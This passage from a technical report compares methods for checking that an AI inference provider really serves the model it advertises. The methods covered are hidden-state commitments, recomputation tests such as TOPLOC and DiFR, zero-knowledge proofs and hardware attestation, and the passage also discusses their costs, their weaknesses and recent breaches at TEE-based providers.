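Liu tested imitation by fine-tuning cheap models to reproduce the claimed model's hidden states, with full access to the library. The best imitation of Qwen3-1.7B scored 4.19, nearly three times the threshold. The best scores were 105.9 for Gemma-2-2B and 43.7 for Gemma-2-9B, where the threshold was 1.09. Training directly on the score did not help. Liu reports 17 attackers in the abstract and 33 in the full results, and the test rejected all of them.

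Imitation also made the substitutes worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 21 to 33 for the best imitation of Qwen3 and from 18 to 8,032 for the best imitation of Gemma-2-2B. Liu counts this as a disadvantage for the attacker, but a provider could avoid it by keeping two copies of the substitute. The copy without imitation training would write the replies, and the trained copy would only produce the features.

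None of the 33 attackers was a quantised copy of the claimed model, which would probably have very similar features. Liu also did not test fully retrained substitutes or claimed models with more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the test would work in the case that motivates it, a 7-billion-parameter model sold as one with 70 billion.

### The comparison with SVIP

Liu also tried 11 of the attackers against an SVIP-style check. All 11 passed, but the commit-open test rejected them all. The SVIP-style check uses Liu's features and threshold, but the provider produces the features only after the auditor asks. It does not use SVIP's own networks or secret.

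The result follows largely from what Liu allowed the attackers to do. In the SVIP-style trials, they answered the check with the claimed model, so they were bound to pass, but in the commit-open trials they had to commit to the substitute's features. They would have passed both kinds of trial if they had been allowed to use the claimed model in each.

The commitment changes how often a cheating provider has to run the claimed model. If auditors check one reply in 100, the SVIP-style check requires it to run the claimed model for 1% of its replies. With commit-open, it has to prepare features for every reply, because it does not know which ones the auditor will open.

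### How much does a parallel run cost?

Liu acknowledges that the commitment does not prove that the opened features came from the served text. Even if they did, they would not show which model generated it. A provider can generate the reply with a substitute model, then run the claimed model on that text to get genuine features.

Liu argues that cheating this way isn't worthwhile because it costs only 3% less than honest service. That figure comes from a test on one graphics card, with 200 prompts and 96-token replies. The claimed model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a substitute could not be much cheaper. Liu cautions that the result may not hold on other hardware or when the provider reuses cached results.

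The saving could be much larger with bigger models. A model writes a reply one token at a time but can read a finished reply in a single pass. *VeriLLM* (2025), which has other computers check a provider's work by rerunning it, estimates that checking takes about 1% as much computation as the original inference.

List prices give a more cautious estimate, assuming that the 20-fold price gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and the fivefold gap between output and input tokens reflect computing costs. For a request with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, having Haiku write the reply and Sonnet read the whole exchange would cost 38% as much as having Sonnet write the reply. With 20,000 input tokens and the same output, as in a late turn of a long session, it would cost 89% as much, because Sonnet still has to read the history.

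The provider can save more by running the claimed model only up to the published layer, since later layers do not affect the hidden states there. If that halves the cost of reading, the two figures fall to 22% and 47%. A parallel run could therefore be very profitable, especially for short requests with long replies.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also uses commitments, and it assumes that a provider will not spend extra computing power to serve a different model. This is reasonable for a provider that wants to save money, but it does not rule out a parallel run that costs less than honest service.

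### Do the scores work on ordinary text?

The scores may be a bigger problem than the cost. The library describes the claimed model's features on 96 fixed prompts, but the auditor opens positions in whatever text the customer received. There is little reason to expect the model's features in a reply about tax law to match those on a prompt about a repeated pattern.

Liu's own analysis of forgery suggests they would not match. Liu considers a provider that never runs the claimed model and invents a list of 32 features. The library contains 1,472 different features, so no list of 32 can match many of the prompts. Liu calculates that the best possible list scores 44.24 against the whole library, 29 times the threshold, and concludes that forgery is infeasible.

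But that minimum applies to any list of 32 features, including an honest provider's, so the auditor would reject an honest position if she scored it against the whole library. Using a random selection of the prompts would not help, because the average score would still be at least 44.24. Yet Liu's honest runs scored between 0.24 and 1.51. Those scores almost certainly came from a different comparison, in which the claimed model read each library prompt and Liu compared its features with that prompt's reference.

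An honest provider would pass that comparison, but so would a forger who copied the published features for the prompt. The auditor would also have to send the library prompts as requests, so a server could pass by forwarding only those requests to the genuine model.

The substitutes' high scores are also hard to interpret. A record with none of the library's features scores 57.38, which is within the range of 52 to 81 for the four plain substitutes. An honest reply on an unrelated subject might score about the same. To set a threshold, an auditor would need the claimed model's scores on ordinary conversations, which Liu does not report.

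Even the existing threshold may be too low for some honest providers. Liu first set it at 1.13, based on 64 runs. When Liu added 48 runs with new random seeds, half of them scored above 1.13, so Liu raised the threshold to 1.509. More runs might raise it again.

An auditor with the claimed model's weights would not need the library. She could run the model on the customer's text and compare its features with the opened ones. Several protocols, including CommitLLM from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, make the provider commit to more of the computation so that someone can recheck it. Rechecking the features would expose invented ones but not a parallel run of the claimed model, because those features are genuine. To catch a parallel run, the auditor would have to test whether the claimed model would have chosen the words in the reply, as *DiFR* does.

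### What the provider has to publish

Liu's protocol requires a published layer, an SAE for that layer, the library and the threshold. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the library's features. But someone has to train the SAE, and Liu notes that none was publicly available for models with 70 billion parameters.

For a proprietary model, only the developer can supply these things. A developer that served a substitute from the start could publish the substitute's features under the claimed model's name, and every check would pass. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name. The developer would also have to publish new references whenever it updated the model, and might not want to reveal so much about how the model works internally.

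The provider has to keep its records until the auditor makes her choice. At the record size Liu uses, the records for a 1,000-token reply take up about 190 kilobytes, far more than the text.

A reseller that does not run the model has no hidden states to record, so it can only pass on the root from the provider that does. This could still help the customer catch a reseller that replaces the reply but keeps the root. Each record includes a hash of the reply, so the hashes would not match when the auditor opened a position. The reseller could also make up its own root, so the customer would need proof, such as a digital signature, that the root came from the provider.

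## Can an auditor recompute an answer or check a proof of it?

Genuine hidden states show that the claimed model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can test this more directly by running the model on the conversation and checking whether it would have produced the reply that the customer received. This check works regardless of which machine answered or how many relays handled the request. As in other audits of ordinary replies, the auditor can choose which turn to check after the reply is sent, so the server can't forward only the audited turns to the claimed model.

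If the weights are secret, the auditor needs a proof from the company that has them.

### One pass over a finished reply

Processing a finished reply takes much less processor time than generating one. During generation, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every new token, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. The auditor already has the whole reply, so she can feed it into the model with the conversation and get scores for every position at once. Each score depends only on earlier tokens, so these are the same scores the model would have produced while generating the reply, apart from rounding errors.

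In a long session, the history in the last request contains every earlier reply, so an auditor can score all the turns in one pass over the final transcript, as long as nobody has edited the history.

Estimates of the saving differ widely. *DiFR* cites a speed-up of three to five times, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with strangers' computers, describes audits up to 100 times faster than writing. A busy provider fetches the weights once for many customers' replies, which probably explains part of the gap. The 1% estimate in *VeriLLM*, mentioned earlier, comes from a formula:

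$$\frac{C_{verify}}{C_{infer}} = \frac{T_{prompt}}{T_{prompt}+T_{output}} = 0.01$$

where C is the cost and T the number of tokens. The ratio is 1% only if the prompt makes up 1% of the tokens. For a late turn with 20,000 tokens of history and a 1,000-token reply, it would be 95%. The formula is also a poor measure of the auditor's work, since she has to process the reply as well as the prompt. Checking one late turn on its own may save little, because she has to read a long history that the provider may have had in its cache.

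### Why exact equality is too strict

Differences in hardware, software and batching cause the small rounding errors described earlier, so the auditor's numbers will not match the provider's exactly, even if both use the same weights. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other customers' tokens are in the same batch.

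A hash of the hidden states doesn't work for this comparison, because changing the last digit of one value changes the whole hash. The auditor needs the values, or a summary that changes only slightly when the values change slightly. She also needs a tolerance wide enough to allow for normal hardware differences but narrow enough to detect a substituted model.

### TOPLOC compares the largest values

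TOPLOC comes from Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the final layer's hidden state, along with their positions. Rounding affects large values much less than small ones, which are often what remains after two large numbers nearly cancel and can therefore change completely. In 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all values.

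Storing 128 values with their positions would take 768 bytes. The provider instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as x and the value as y. Its 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and two more bytes hold a number that shortens the positions. Each commitment is therefore 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for sending the full hidden states.

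The auditor runs the claimed model over the text, finds the 128 largest values in her run, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at the position of each one. If the provider did not include that position, the polynomial gives an arbitrary number, which usually counts as a mismatch. For models that run in bf16, a common 16-bit format, she rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, she also compares the remaining digits, called the mantissa, and rejects the reply if these differ by more than 10 units on average or by a median of more than 8.

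The table shows how far these limits were from the results in *TOPLOC*, which used up to 400 prompts with 512-token replies.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Claimed model, on other hardware or software | 28 at most |
| Claimed model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| Claimed model with a hidden instruction to advertise vitamins | 95 at least |
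| A different model | 125 at least |

The test made no errors in these trials. But the researchers chose the limits after looking at the same kind of error statistics, so an auditor should expect some errors on new hardware. The test also detected when a provider used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Its margin for 8-bit numbers was small, and the researchers doubt that it can reliably detect them unless the auditor and the provider use the same hardware and software.

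*TOPLOC* acknowledges that a parallel run defeats its method. *DiFR* describes evidence like TOPLOC's as proof of "reconstructability", meaning that the claimed model can reproduce the hidden states from the text, regardless of what generated the text.

TOPLOC can still be useful when nobody gains much from this attack. INTELLECT-2's operators pay strangers for valid batches of work and penalise invalid ones. They check batches at random, so a computer's owner doesn't know in advance which ones will be checked. They also separately check how the computer chose its tokens.

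### DiFR shares the random numbers

To catch a parallel run, the auditor has to check how the provider chose each token. This is difficult when the choice is random, because the claimed model could plausibly have written many different replies. *DiFR* rules out most of these alternatives by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed.

Many servers choose tokens with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The model gives each token i a score z, the server adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and the token with the highest total wins:

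$$s_i = z_i + T g_i$$

This gives each token the same probability as the formula at the start of the report. But anyone who knows the seed can recreate every g, so the claimed model's weights almost completely determine the reply. The auditor calculates the totals herself and measures the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the provider returned:

$$\delta = \max_i s_i - s_{returned}$$

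Suppose the temperature is 1 and the claimed model is choosing a colour:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2.00 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| Green | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.32 |
| Teal | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The provider should return "green", which has a gap of zero. If it returns "blue", the gap is only 0.01, and a rounding error could easily explain it. If it returns "teal", the gap is 2.82, which is strong evidence that something else chose the token. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones so that one strange token cannot dominate the average.

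The provider sends only the text. To set the tolerance, the auditor first measures the gaps in honest runs on the kinds of hardware she wants to accept. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest.

The researchers tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They looked only for small changes to the claimed model, which should be harder to detect than a switch to a different model. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the altered service scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

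| Change | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored at 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache stored at 8 bits | 0.92 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

An auditor needs about 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit copy and 10,000 to detect the 8-bit cache, with false alarms in at most 1% of honest batches. A single long reply can have 1,000 tokens, so this test could show that a particular turn came from a substitute. None of the statistical tests on ordinary replies can do that reliably.

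A provider can fool simpler tests that only measure how probable the text is under the claimed model. The researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its text was, on average, as probable as the original's. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while the test with the shared seed still detected the copy.

Choosing the tolerance is harder than it appears from these results. When the researchers ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average gap was 0.06, larger than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest baseline because they considered the difference too large. An auditor who did the same would flag a host that served the right weights with that software.

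The customer must also be able to set the seed, and the provider must disclose how its server uses it. If the provider speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the claimed model to accept or reject, the auditor may also need a record of those decisions. The researchers outline a method for this but did not test it.

Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers that a provider would have to share, so customers can already run the test on open-weight models at that setting. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were about as close to the 16-bit original as its description implied, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the original. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older message format and system prompt, which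 probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this version of the test by serving the claimed model only at temperature zero.

*DiFR* describes a second test, which compares hidden states. The provider multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix to shorten it to a few numbers. The auditor does the same with the hidden states she computed and measures the distance between the two results. This test detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed less data than TOPLOC, but a parallel run defeats it in the same way. *DiFR* recommends using both tests for critical work.

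### TensorCommitments checks a few entries

Recomputing a reply takes powerful hardware. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report tests in which auditing a 13-billion-parameter model with TOPLOC used 71 GB of graphics memory. Their own method lets an auditor with an ordinary computer recheck small parts of the calculation.

Along with the reply, the provider sends one short value that commits it to the hidden states after every block of layers. The auditor then picks some layers and entries at random. For each entry, the provider reveals the entry and the inputs used to compute it. The auditor checks that these match the commitment, then recomputes the entry from the inputs and the claimed model's weights, allowing a small difference for rounding.

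The commitment uses polynomials instead of the hashes in a Merkle tree. If a polynomial f has the value y at the point ω, then f(X) − y is divisible by X − ω:

$$f(X) - y = q(X)(X-\omega)$$

For example, f(X) = X² + 1 has the value 5 at X = 2, and X² + 1 − 5 = (X + 2)(X − 2). If the provider falsely claimed the value was 6, it would need to divide X² − 5 by X − 2, which leaves a remainder. The provider turns its hidden states into a similar polynomial with several variables. The auditor checks the equation at a point that neither side knows, using encrypted values that a trusted party published in advance. Anyone who knew the point could fake a proof of a false value, so the trusted party must delete it.

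Baser and colleagues timed an inference with LLaMA2-13B at 10.2 seconds. The provider needed another 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to prepare its evidence, and the auditor needed 12 milliseconds (0.12%) to check it. The provider's overhead was also below 1% on three newer models with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

The method detected 96.0% of attacks on LLaMA2-13B, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC. TOPLOC often missed attacks that added noise to early layers or swapped names or adjectives in the prompt, because these hardly changed the final layer. The two methods did about equally well on TOPLOC's own altered prompts. The main comparison does not include a false-positive rate, so it does not show how many honest providers the tolerance would exclude.

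The auditor can only catch errors in the entries she samples. Baser and colleagues show that the chance of missing a false record is at most about

$$1-p\left[1-(1-\rho)^k\right]$$

where p is the chance that she picks a particular false layer, ρ is the share of false entries in it and k is the number she checks. With p = 50%, ρ = 10% and k = 20, she catches the provider at least 44% of the time. The choice of layers must be partly random. If she always checked the layers that matter most, a provider who knew her rule could cheat in the others.

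A provider could produce correct hidden states by running the promised model in parallel with the one that answers, so the auditor also has to check how the provider chose each token, as *DiFR* does.

### VeriLLM pays other computers to check

Customers who cannot run the claimed model might hire someone else to do it. *VeriLLM* splits a model into segments across a network of independent computers. For each segment, one computer runs the model and signs a Merkle root of the hidden states for every token. Several others then rerun the segment over the finished text and compare the results. They detect a smaller or quantised model if its hidden states differ from theirs by more than a tolerance based on measurements from real hardware.

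Because most replies are honest, a hired checker could save money by approving everything without running the model. VeriLLM therefore makes each checker commit to the hidden states it computes before a program on a blockchain picks random entries for it to reveal. A checker whose entries are too far off loses a deposit.

Dishonest checkers could also outvote honest ones. If 30 of 100 checkers are dishonest and the network picks five at random, the dishonest ones will have a majority about 16% of the time. VeriLLM lets the provider appeal once to a new group, and argues that this is enough to make honest voting the best strategy if most checkers in the whole network are honest. But customers have to trust that most are, and every checker processes data from their conversations.

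### When the weights are secret

The developer of a proprietary model won't give its weights to an auditor, so the developer has to recompute the answer itself and prove the result. In IMMACULATE, the system by Guo and colleagues, the developer first publishes a commitment to a full-precision reference model. With every answer, it also sends a commitment to the scores (logits) it used to choose each token. The auditor sends ordinary requests and waits until she has received an answer before revealing who she is and asking for a proof.

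The proof shows that the answer follows from the committed scores. It also compares them with the reference model's scores on the same text, and the auditor learns only how far apart the two sets of scores are. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the two invented models in the earlier colour example, it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.2.

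Honest rounding errors rarely change the probabilities by much. The table shows how often the distance at a token was greater than 0.1.

| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit service | 8-bit copy | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | Not tested |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a chosen distance. This test caught 42% to 99% of answers from the smaller models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from 8-bit copies. Guo and colleagues estimate that it flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but they extrapolated this statistically from only a few thousand answers, none of which caused a false alarm.

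The formula for random checks shows how many audits this takes. Suppose the auditor checks 1% of answers and the provider substitutes 10%. Each answer then has a 0.1% chance of being both substituted and audited, and over 3,000 answers the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1-(1-0.01\times0.10)^{3000}\approx 95\%$$

That is enough only if an audit always exposes a substitute. Guo and colleagues also arrive at about 3,000, but they are counting audited answers. In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of answers and an audit catches a false answer only 1% of the time. If the auditor checks 1% of all answers, the provider would have to serve 300,000 answers before 3,000 had been audited.

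The method therefore detects some substitutions more reliably than others. Suppose a smaller model takes over halfway through a session, and an audit of any turn it answered catches it 42% of the time. Auditing ten random turns from the whole session then has a 91% chance of detecting the change. If the substitute is an 8-bit copy that each such audit catches 1.3% of the time, the chance is only 6%.

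Recording and committing to the scores slows an honest service by 1% or less, but in the experiments each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as writing the answer. At that rate, proving 1% of all answers would take several times as long as writing all of them. Guo and colleagues instead assume that auditors select fewer than one request in 100,000. This makes sense for a public auditor of a large service, but few individual customers could expect proofs for their own sessions.

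The strength of the proof also depends on who controls the random numbers used for sampling. If the provider can choose them after generating the text, it may be able to make a substitute model's output look like an unlikely sample from the claimed model. Fixing the seed before the request, as *DiFR* does, would prevent this.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues produced the proofs inside a hardware enclave, whose guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer. The same design could use zero-knowledge proofs, which do not require trusted hardware, but the team did not test that version.

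### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, an AI provider can convince an auditor that weights matching a published commitment turn a given prompt into a given output, without revealing the weights. Unlike a statistical test, a valid proof leaves only a negligible chance that the calculation was wrong.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. Rather than multiply them, an auditor can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

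$$A(Br) = Cr$$

A wrong C almost never passes the check. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 50 million. Proof systems for language models apply related random checks to commitments, so the auditor never sees the matrices. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, such as turning scores into probabilities, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

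The prover has to do far more work than the auditor. The standard example for large models is zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024. According to Baser and colleagues, zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one inference with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and about four seconds to check the proof. *DiFR* also gives 803 seconds as the proving time, but *TOPLOC* gives it as the checking time. The commitments take another 986 seconds.

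*TOPLOC* multiplies these times by 2,000 tokens and concludes that one long reply would take weeks. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the prover could prove a single pass over the finished reply and shouldn't have to commit to the same weights again for every token. Even so, 803 seconds is about 80 times the 10.2 seconds that Baser and colleagues measured for inference.

Later results are hard to compare. *DiFR* cites about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B with ZKTorch, a 2025 program that converts many kinds of model into provable form. *VeriLLM* cites a speed-up of 54 to 158 times for another system, DeepProve, but does not give the size of the model. Baser and colleagues still used zkLLM as their cryptographic benchmark in 2026. None of these figures comes close to the speed a live session with a large model would need.

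Numerical precision is also a problem. Guo and colleagues note that systems such as zkLLM require whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern graphics processors. If the provider generates replies with ordinary rounding and then proves a whole-number version, the two calculations may choose different tokens. The provider must then serve the slower whole-number version or, as in IMMACULATE, prove that the difference is small.

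### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the committed weights produced the answer but, like the earlier commitments, doesn't show that those weights belong to the advertised model. For an open-weight model, anyone can check this by calculating the commitment from the published file and comparing it with the provider's. For a proprietary model, customers can check only that the commitment stays the same. This is still useful in a long session, because if every turn has a valid proof for the same commitment, the model did not change.

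The auditor also needs to know what the model read. A hidden system prompt changes the scores, as TOPLOC's taco test shows, so recomputing without it can make an honest provider look dishonest. Many APIs hide the model's reasoning, which also affects the visible answer. Recomputation works best when the provider discloses every token. A proof can keep some tokens secret, but the customer then has to trust the provider's choice of hidden instructions unless the provider has committed to those too.

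An audit does not protect the customer from a reply they have already acted on. If a proof arrives 13 minutes after the reply, a coding agent may already have deleted files or sent an email. The customer could hold each reply until it passes the check, which is realistic when the check takes milliseconds. But the fast methods either require open weights or check only a sample of the calculation, so a careful customer might use a slower check and wait for it only before actions that are hard to undo.

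## Can hardware attestation or signatures tie each answer to a model?

A provider can use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show which weights it has loaded, with a tiny fraction of the computation a zero-knowledge proof needs. A TEE is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's operator, who can start and stop the program but cannot read or change its memory. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. A customer who relies on the attestation trusts the chip's maker instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust of the defences they reviewed.

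### An attested session, step by step

A language model does most of its calculations on a graphics processor, but the program that controls it runs on an ordinary processor, so both need protection. Cai and colleagues describe an endpoint that combines two kinds of TEE. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates a virtual machine on the ordinary processor. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, available on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, protects the graphics processor's memory and the link between the two. A session with such an endpoint could work like this:

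1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and the start-up files. The result is called the measurement. One of the start-up programs checks the disk, so the measurement also covers the inference software.
2. The inference software hashes the weights and compares the result with the expected hash for that model name. If the expected hash is among the measured files, the measurement fixes the weights too.
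3. The software creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The customer sends a new random number.
5. The processor signs a report, using a key that the chip maker has certified:

$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{chip}\big(m,\; n,\; H(K)\big)$$

Here m is the measurement, n the customer's random number and H(K) a hash of the public key from step 3.

6. The customer checks the signature, the random number and the measurement. She then opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can complete.

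The measurement is a hash, so the customer needs to know which software it matches. Cai and colleagues therefore require open-source inference software, which anyone can build and measure, though the weights can stay secret.

If the checks pass and the TEE is sound, the customer knows which weights produced the answer. This is stronger evidence than testing the replies would provide, because an 8-bit copy of the model has a different hash from the original even when their replies are almost impossible to tell apart. If the measured files include the system prompt and sampling settings, the customer also knows those are unchanged.

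### Why the report has to include a key

If the report contained only the measurement and the random number, a dishonest relay could rent one genuine machine that runs the claimed model and send it the customer's number. The machine would return a valid signed report, which the relay would pass on, and all the customer's checks would succeed. The relay could then answer every request with a substitute model on another machine, because the random number proves only that the relay could reach a genuine machine.

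When the report includes the key, the relay can still pass on a genuine attestation, but it cannot read the requests or write replies that the customer's software will accept. It can either forward the encrypted session to the genuine machine, in which case the customer gets the claimed model, or break the connection.

Many relays need to read requests to route them, which rules out encryption all the way from the customer to the TEE. In that case, the software inside the TEE can sign every reply with its private key, and the relay can pass on the signature. The customer must then reject any reply without one.

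A similar gap can exist inside a single machine, which needs one attestation for the ordinary processor and another for the graphics processor. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Nvidia's reports are not tied to the virtual machine that uses the graphics processor, so an attacker could present a genuine report from a different graphics processor. Phala, which sells access to models in TEEs, was planning to add a start-up check of the graphics processor's confidential mode when it published a security update for dstack, its TEE software.

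### What it costs in speed

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a Hopper chip, with and without the TEE:

| Measure | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, one request at a time | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request at a time | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

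The last row matters most to a busy provider, which serves many customers at once and bills by the token. But the test used a small model on one graphics processor. A flagship model needs several, and protecting the data that passes between them could raise the overhead. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle, because providers must have suitable hardware and be willing to offer attestations.

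### Keeping the guarantee for hours

An attestation describes a machine at one moment, but an agent's session can last for hours. The operator cannot replace the weights in a running TEE unless the measured software allows it. The software should therefore check the weights' hash every time it loads a model, not only when the machine starts.

The session may also move between machines, because each turn is a separate request. Signing each reply deals with this. The software in the TEE could sign three hashes together:

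$$\text{Sign}_K\big(H(\text{request}),\; H(\text{reply}),\; H(\text{weights})\big)$$

If the weights hash is the same at every turn, the weights did not change. The request contains the whole history, so the signature would also expose a relay that cut out early turns to save tokens. Checking a signature takes well under a millisecond, so the customer can check every reply. With no separate probes to recognise, a relay can't evade detection by forwarding only the probes to the real model.

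A new machine, or the same machine after a restart, may have a new key, so the customer needs a new attestation before she accepts signatures from it. Otherwise the provider could attest one machine at the start of the session and send later turns to a machine outside any TEE.

In dstack, the attestation ties the key to the measured software rather than to one session. An attacker who copied the private key could impersonate the TEE until customers stopped accepting that software version. Phala accepts this risk because the attacker would first have to extract the key from the TEE, and it considers revoking the software's measurement the right response. Customers could limit the damage by requesting a fresh report every hour. If the software makes a new key at each restart, the stolen key would fail this check after the next restart.

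Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, build repeated checks into the generation of text. Their system is for phones and similar devices, where the TEE is too small to hold a language model. The model runs outside it, and after every 50 to 500 tokens the TEE checks a hidden watermark in a few randomly chosen layers. If an attacker has altered t of the model's M layers and each round checks k of them, the chance of escaping r rounds is

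$$\left(\frac{\binom{M-t}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}\right)^r$$

If an attacker alters four of a model's 32 layers and each round checks four, the attacker avoids detection 57% of the time in one round and 0.4% of the time over ten. But the device could run the genuine model only for the checks. To prevent this, AttestLLM relies on a trusted operating system to report changes to the running model. A cloud customer has no reason to trust the provider's operating system, so keeping the whole model inside the TEE is safer.

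### Breaches of attested services

An attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is secure. In November 2026, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, which sells access to models in TEEs. The attacker used a flaw in the serving program SGLang to run code on the server, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). On 8 November, the attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator but not from flaws in the software inside the TEE.

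NEAR AI reported exposed data, not a substituted model. But someone who can run code inside a TEE could probably also change which model answers, or misuse the signing key, without changing the start-up measurement. A dishonest provider could attack its own server this way, since it can send requests like any customer. Customers should therefore stop accepting the measurement of any software version with a known flaw that allows this.

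Phala also had a breach that autumn. According to a Phala statement reported by Enter.co, a Spanish-language technology site, an attacker compromised a server that handled requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. The attacker took application credentials from virtual machines. The breach took place on 21 and 22 October and may have lasted until 8 November. Enter.co counts Phala among three providers that OpenRouter removed after the security company Dragos tested for leaks, but according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them.

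The compromised server probably ran in a TEE. Phala's catalogue entry, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), labels the model "GPU TEE" and lists Phala as the provider. But the entry does not mention the breach, and the label may not describe the machines that handled OpenRouter's requests in October.

The entry also lists a signed receipt with hashes, a report on Phala's gateway and an attested connection to the server behind it, but it does not specify whether any of the hashes covers the model's weights. A customer would have to examine a receipt before treating the label as evidence of which model answered.

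Phala had a different problem in June 2026, when an attacker exploited a flaw in its management software to replace the start-up scripts on other customers' confidential machines with ones that copied out the customers' secrets. Phala says the attack did not affect the TEEs or the chain of attestations. By that account, the hardware worked properly while running the attacker's scripts. A customer who relies on a TEE needs to know who can change the instructions it runs and whether such a change would alter the measurement.

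### Trusting the hardware and the people near it

Since 2025, researchers have published physical attacks that let someone with access to a machine forge attestations. This seriously weakens attestation as a defence against model substitution, because the operator who would profit from substituting a model may also have the machine in its own building. A reseller that rents TEEs in a large cloud company's data centre lacks this access, so its attestations are better evidence than those from an unknown operator's own servers.

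After one such attack on SGX, an older Intel system, Phala shut down all its SGX machines and moved to TDX and Nvidia's hardware, which it said the attack had not been shown to affect. A later attack worked against TDX too. In response, Phala acknowledged that an attestation shows what is running but not where the machine is or who has physical access to it. It proposed tying attestations to a list of known processors in verified data centres. Customers would then also have to trust whoever inspects the data centres and maintains the list.

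The customer also has to trust the chip maker. If Intel, AMD or Nvidia certified a false key, or lost control of its keys, a forged report would look the same as a genuine one. A zero-knowledge proof of the calculation does not depend on the chip maker, but it requires far more computation.

Even the software that checks attestations can be faulty. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) describes a flaw in dcap-qvl, a library that verifies Intel's reports. Versions before 0.3.9 did not properly check some of the data that identifies Intel's signing software, so they could have accepted a forged report from an attacker. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Phala says it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the problems covered by its security update, and advised the library's users to install the latest version.

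### What a hash of secret weights shows

As with the commitment in a zero-knowledge proof, customers can match the hash to a public file only if the model is open-weight. For a proprietary model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash. A customer could run a behavioural test once to decide whether the model suits her, and then check the hash to confirm that the weights haven't changed.

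### Which services attest to the weights

Commercial services use "attested" and "TEE" for quite different arrangements. 0G Labs' *DeepSeek V4 Pro is live on 0G Private Computer* (2026) describes two of them under one address. The company runs its proprietary model, 0GM-1.0, inside a TEE on its own graphics processors. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it attests only the connection to a copy that Alibaba hosts.

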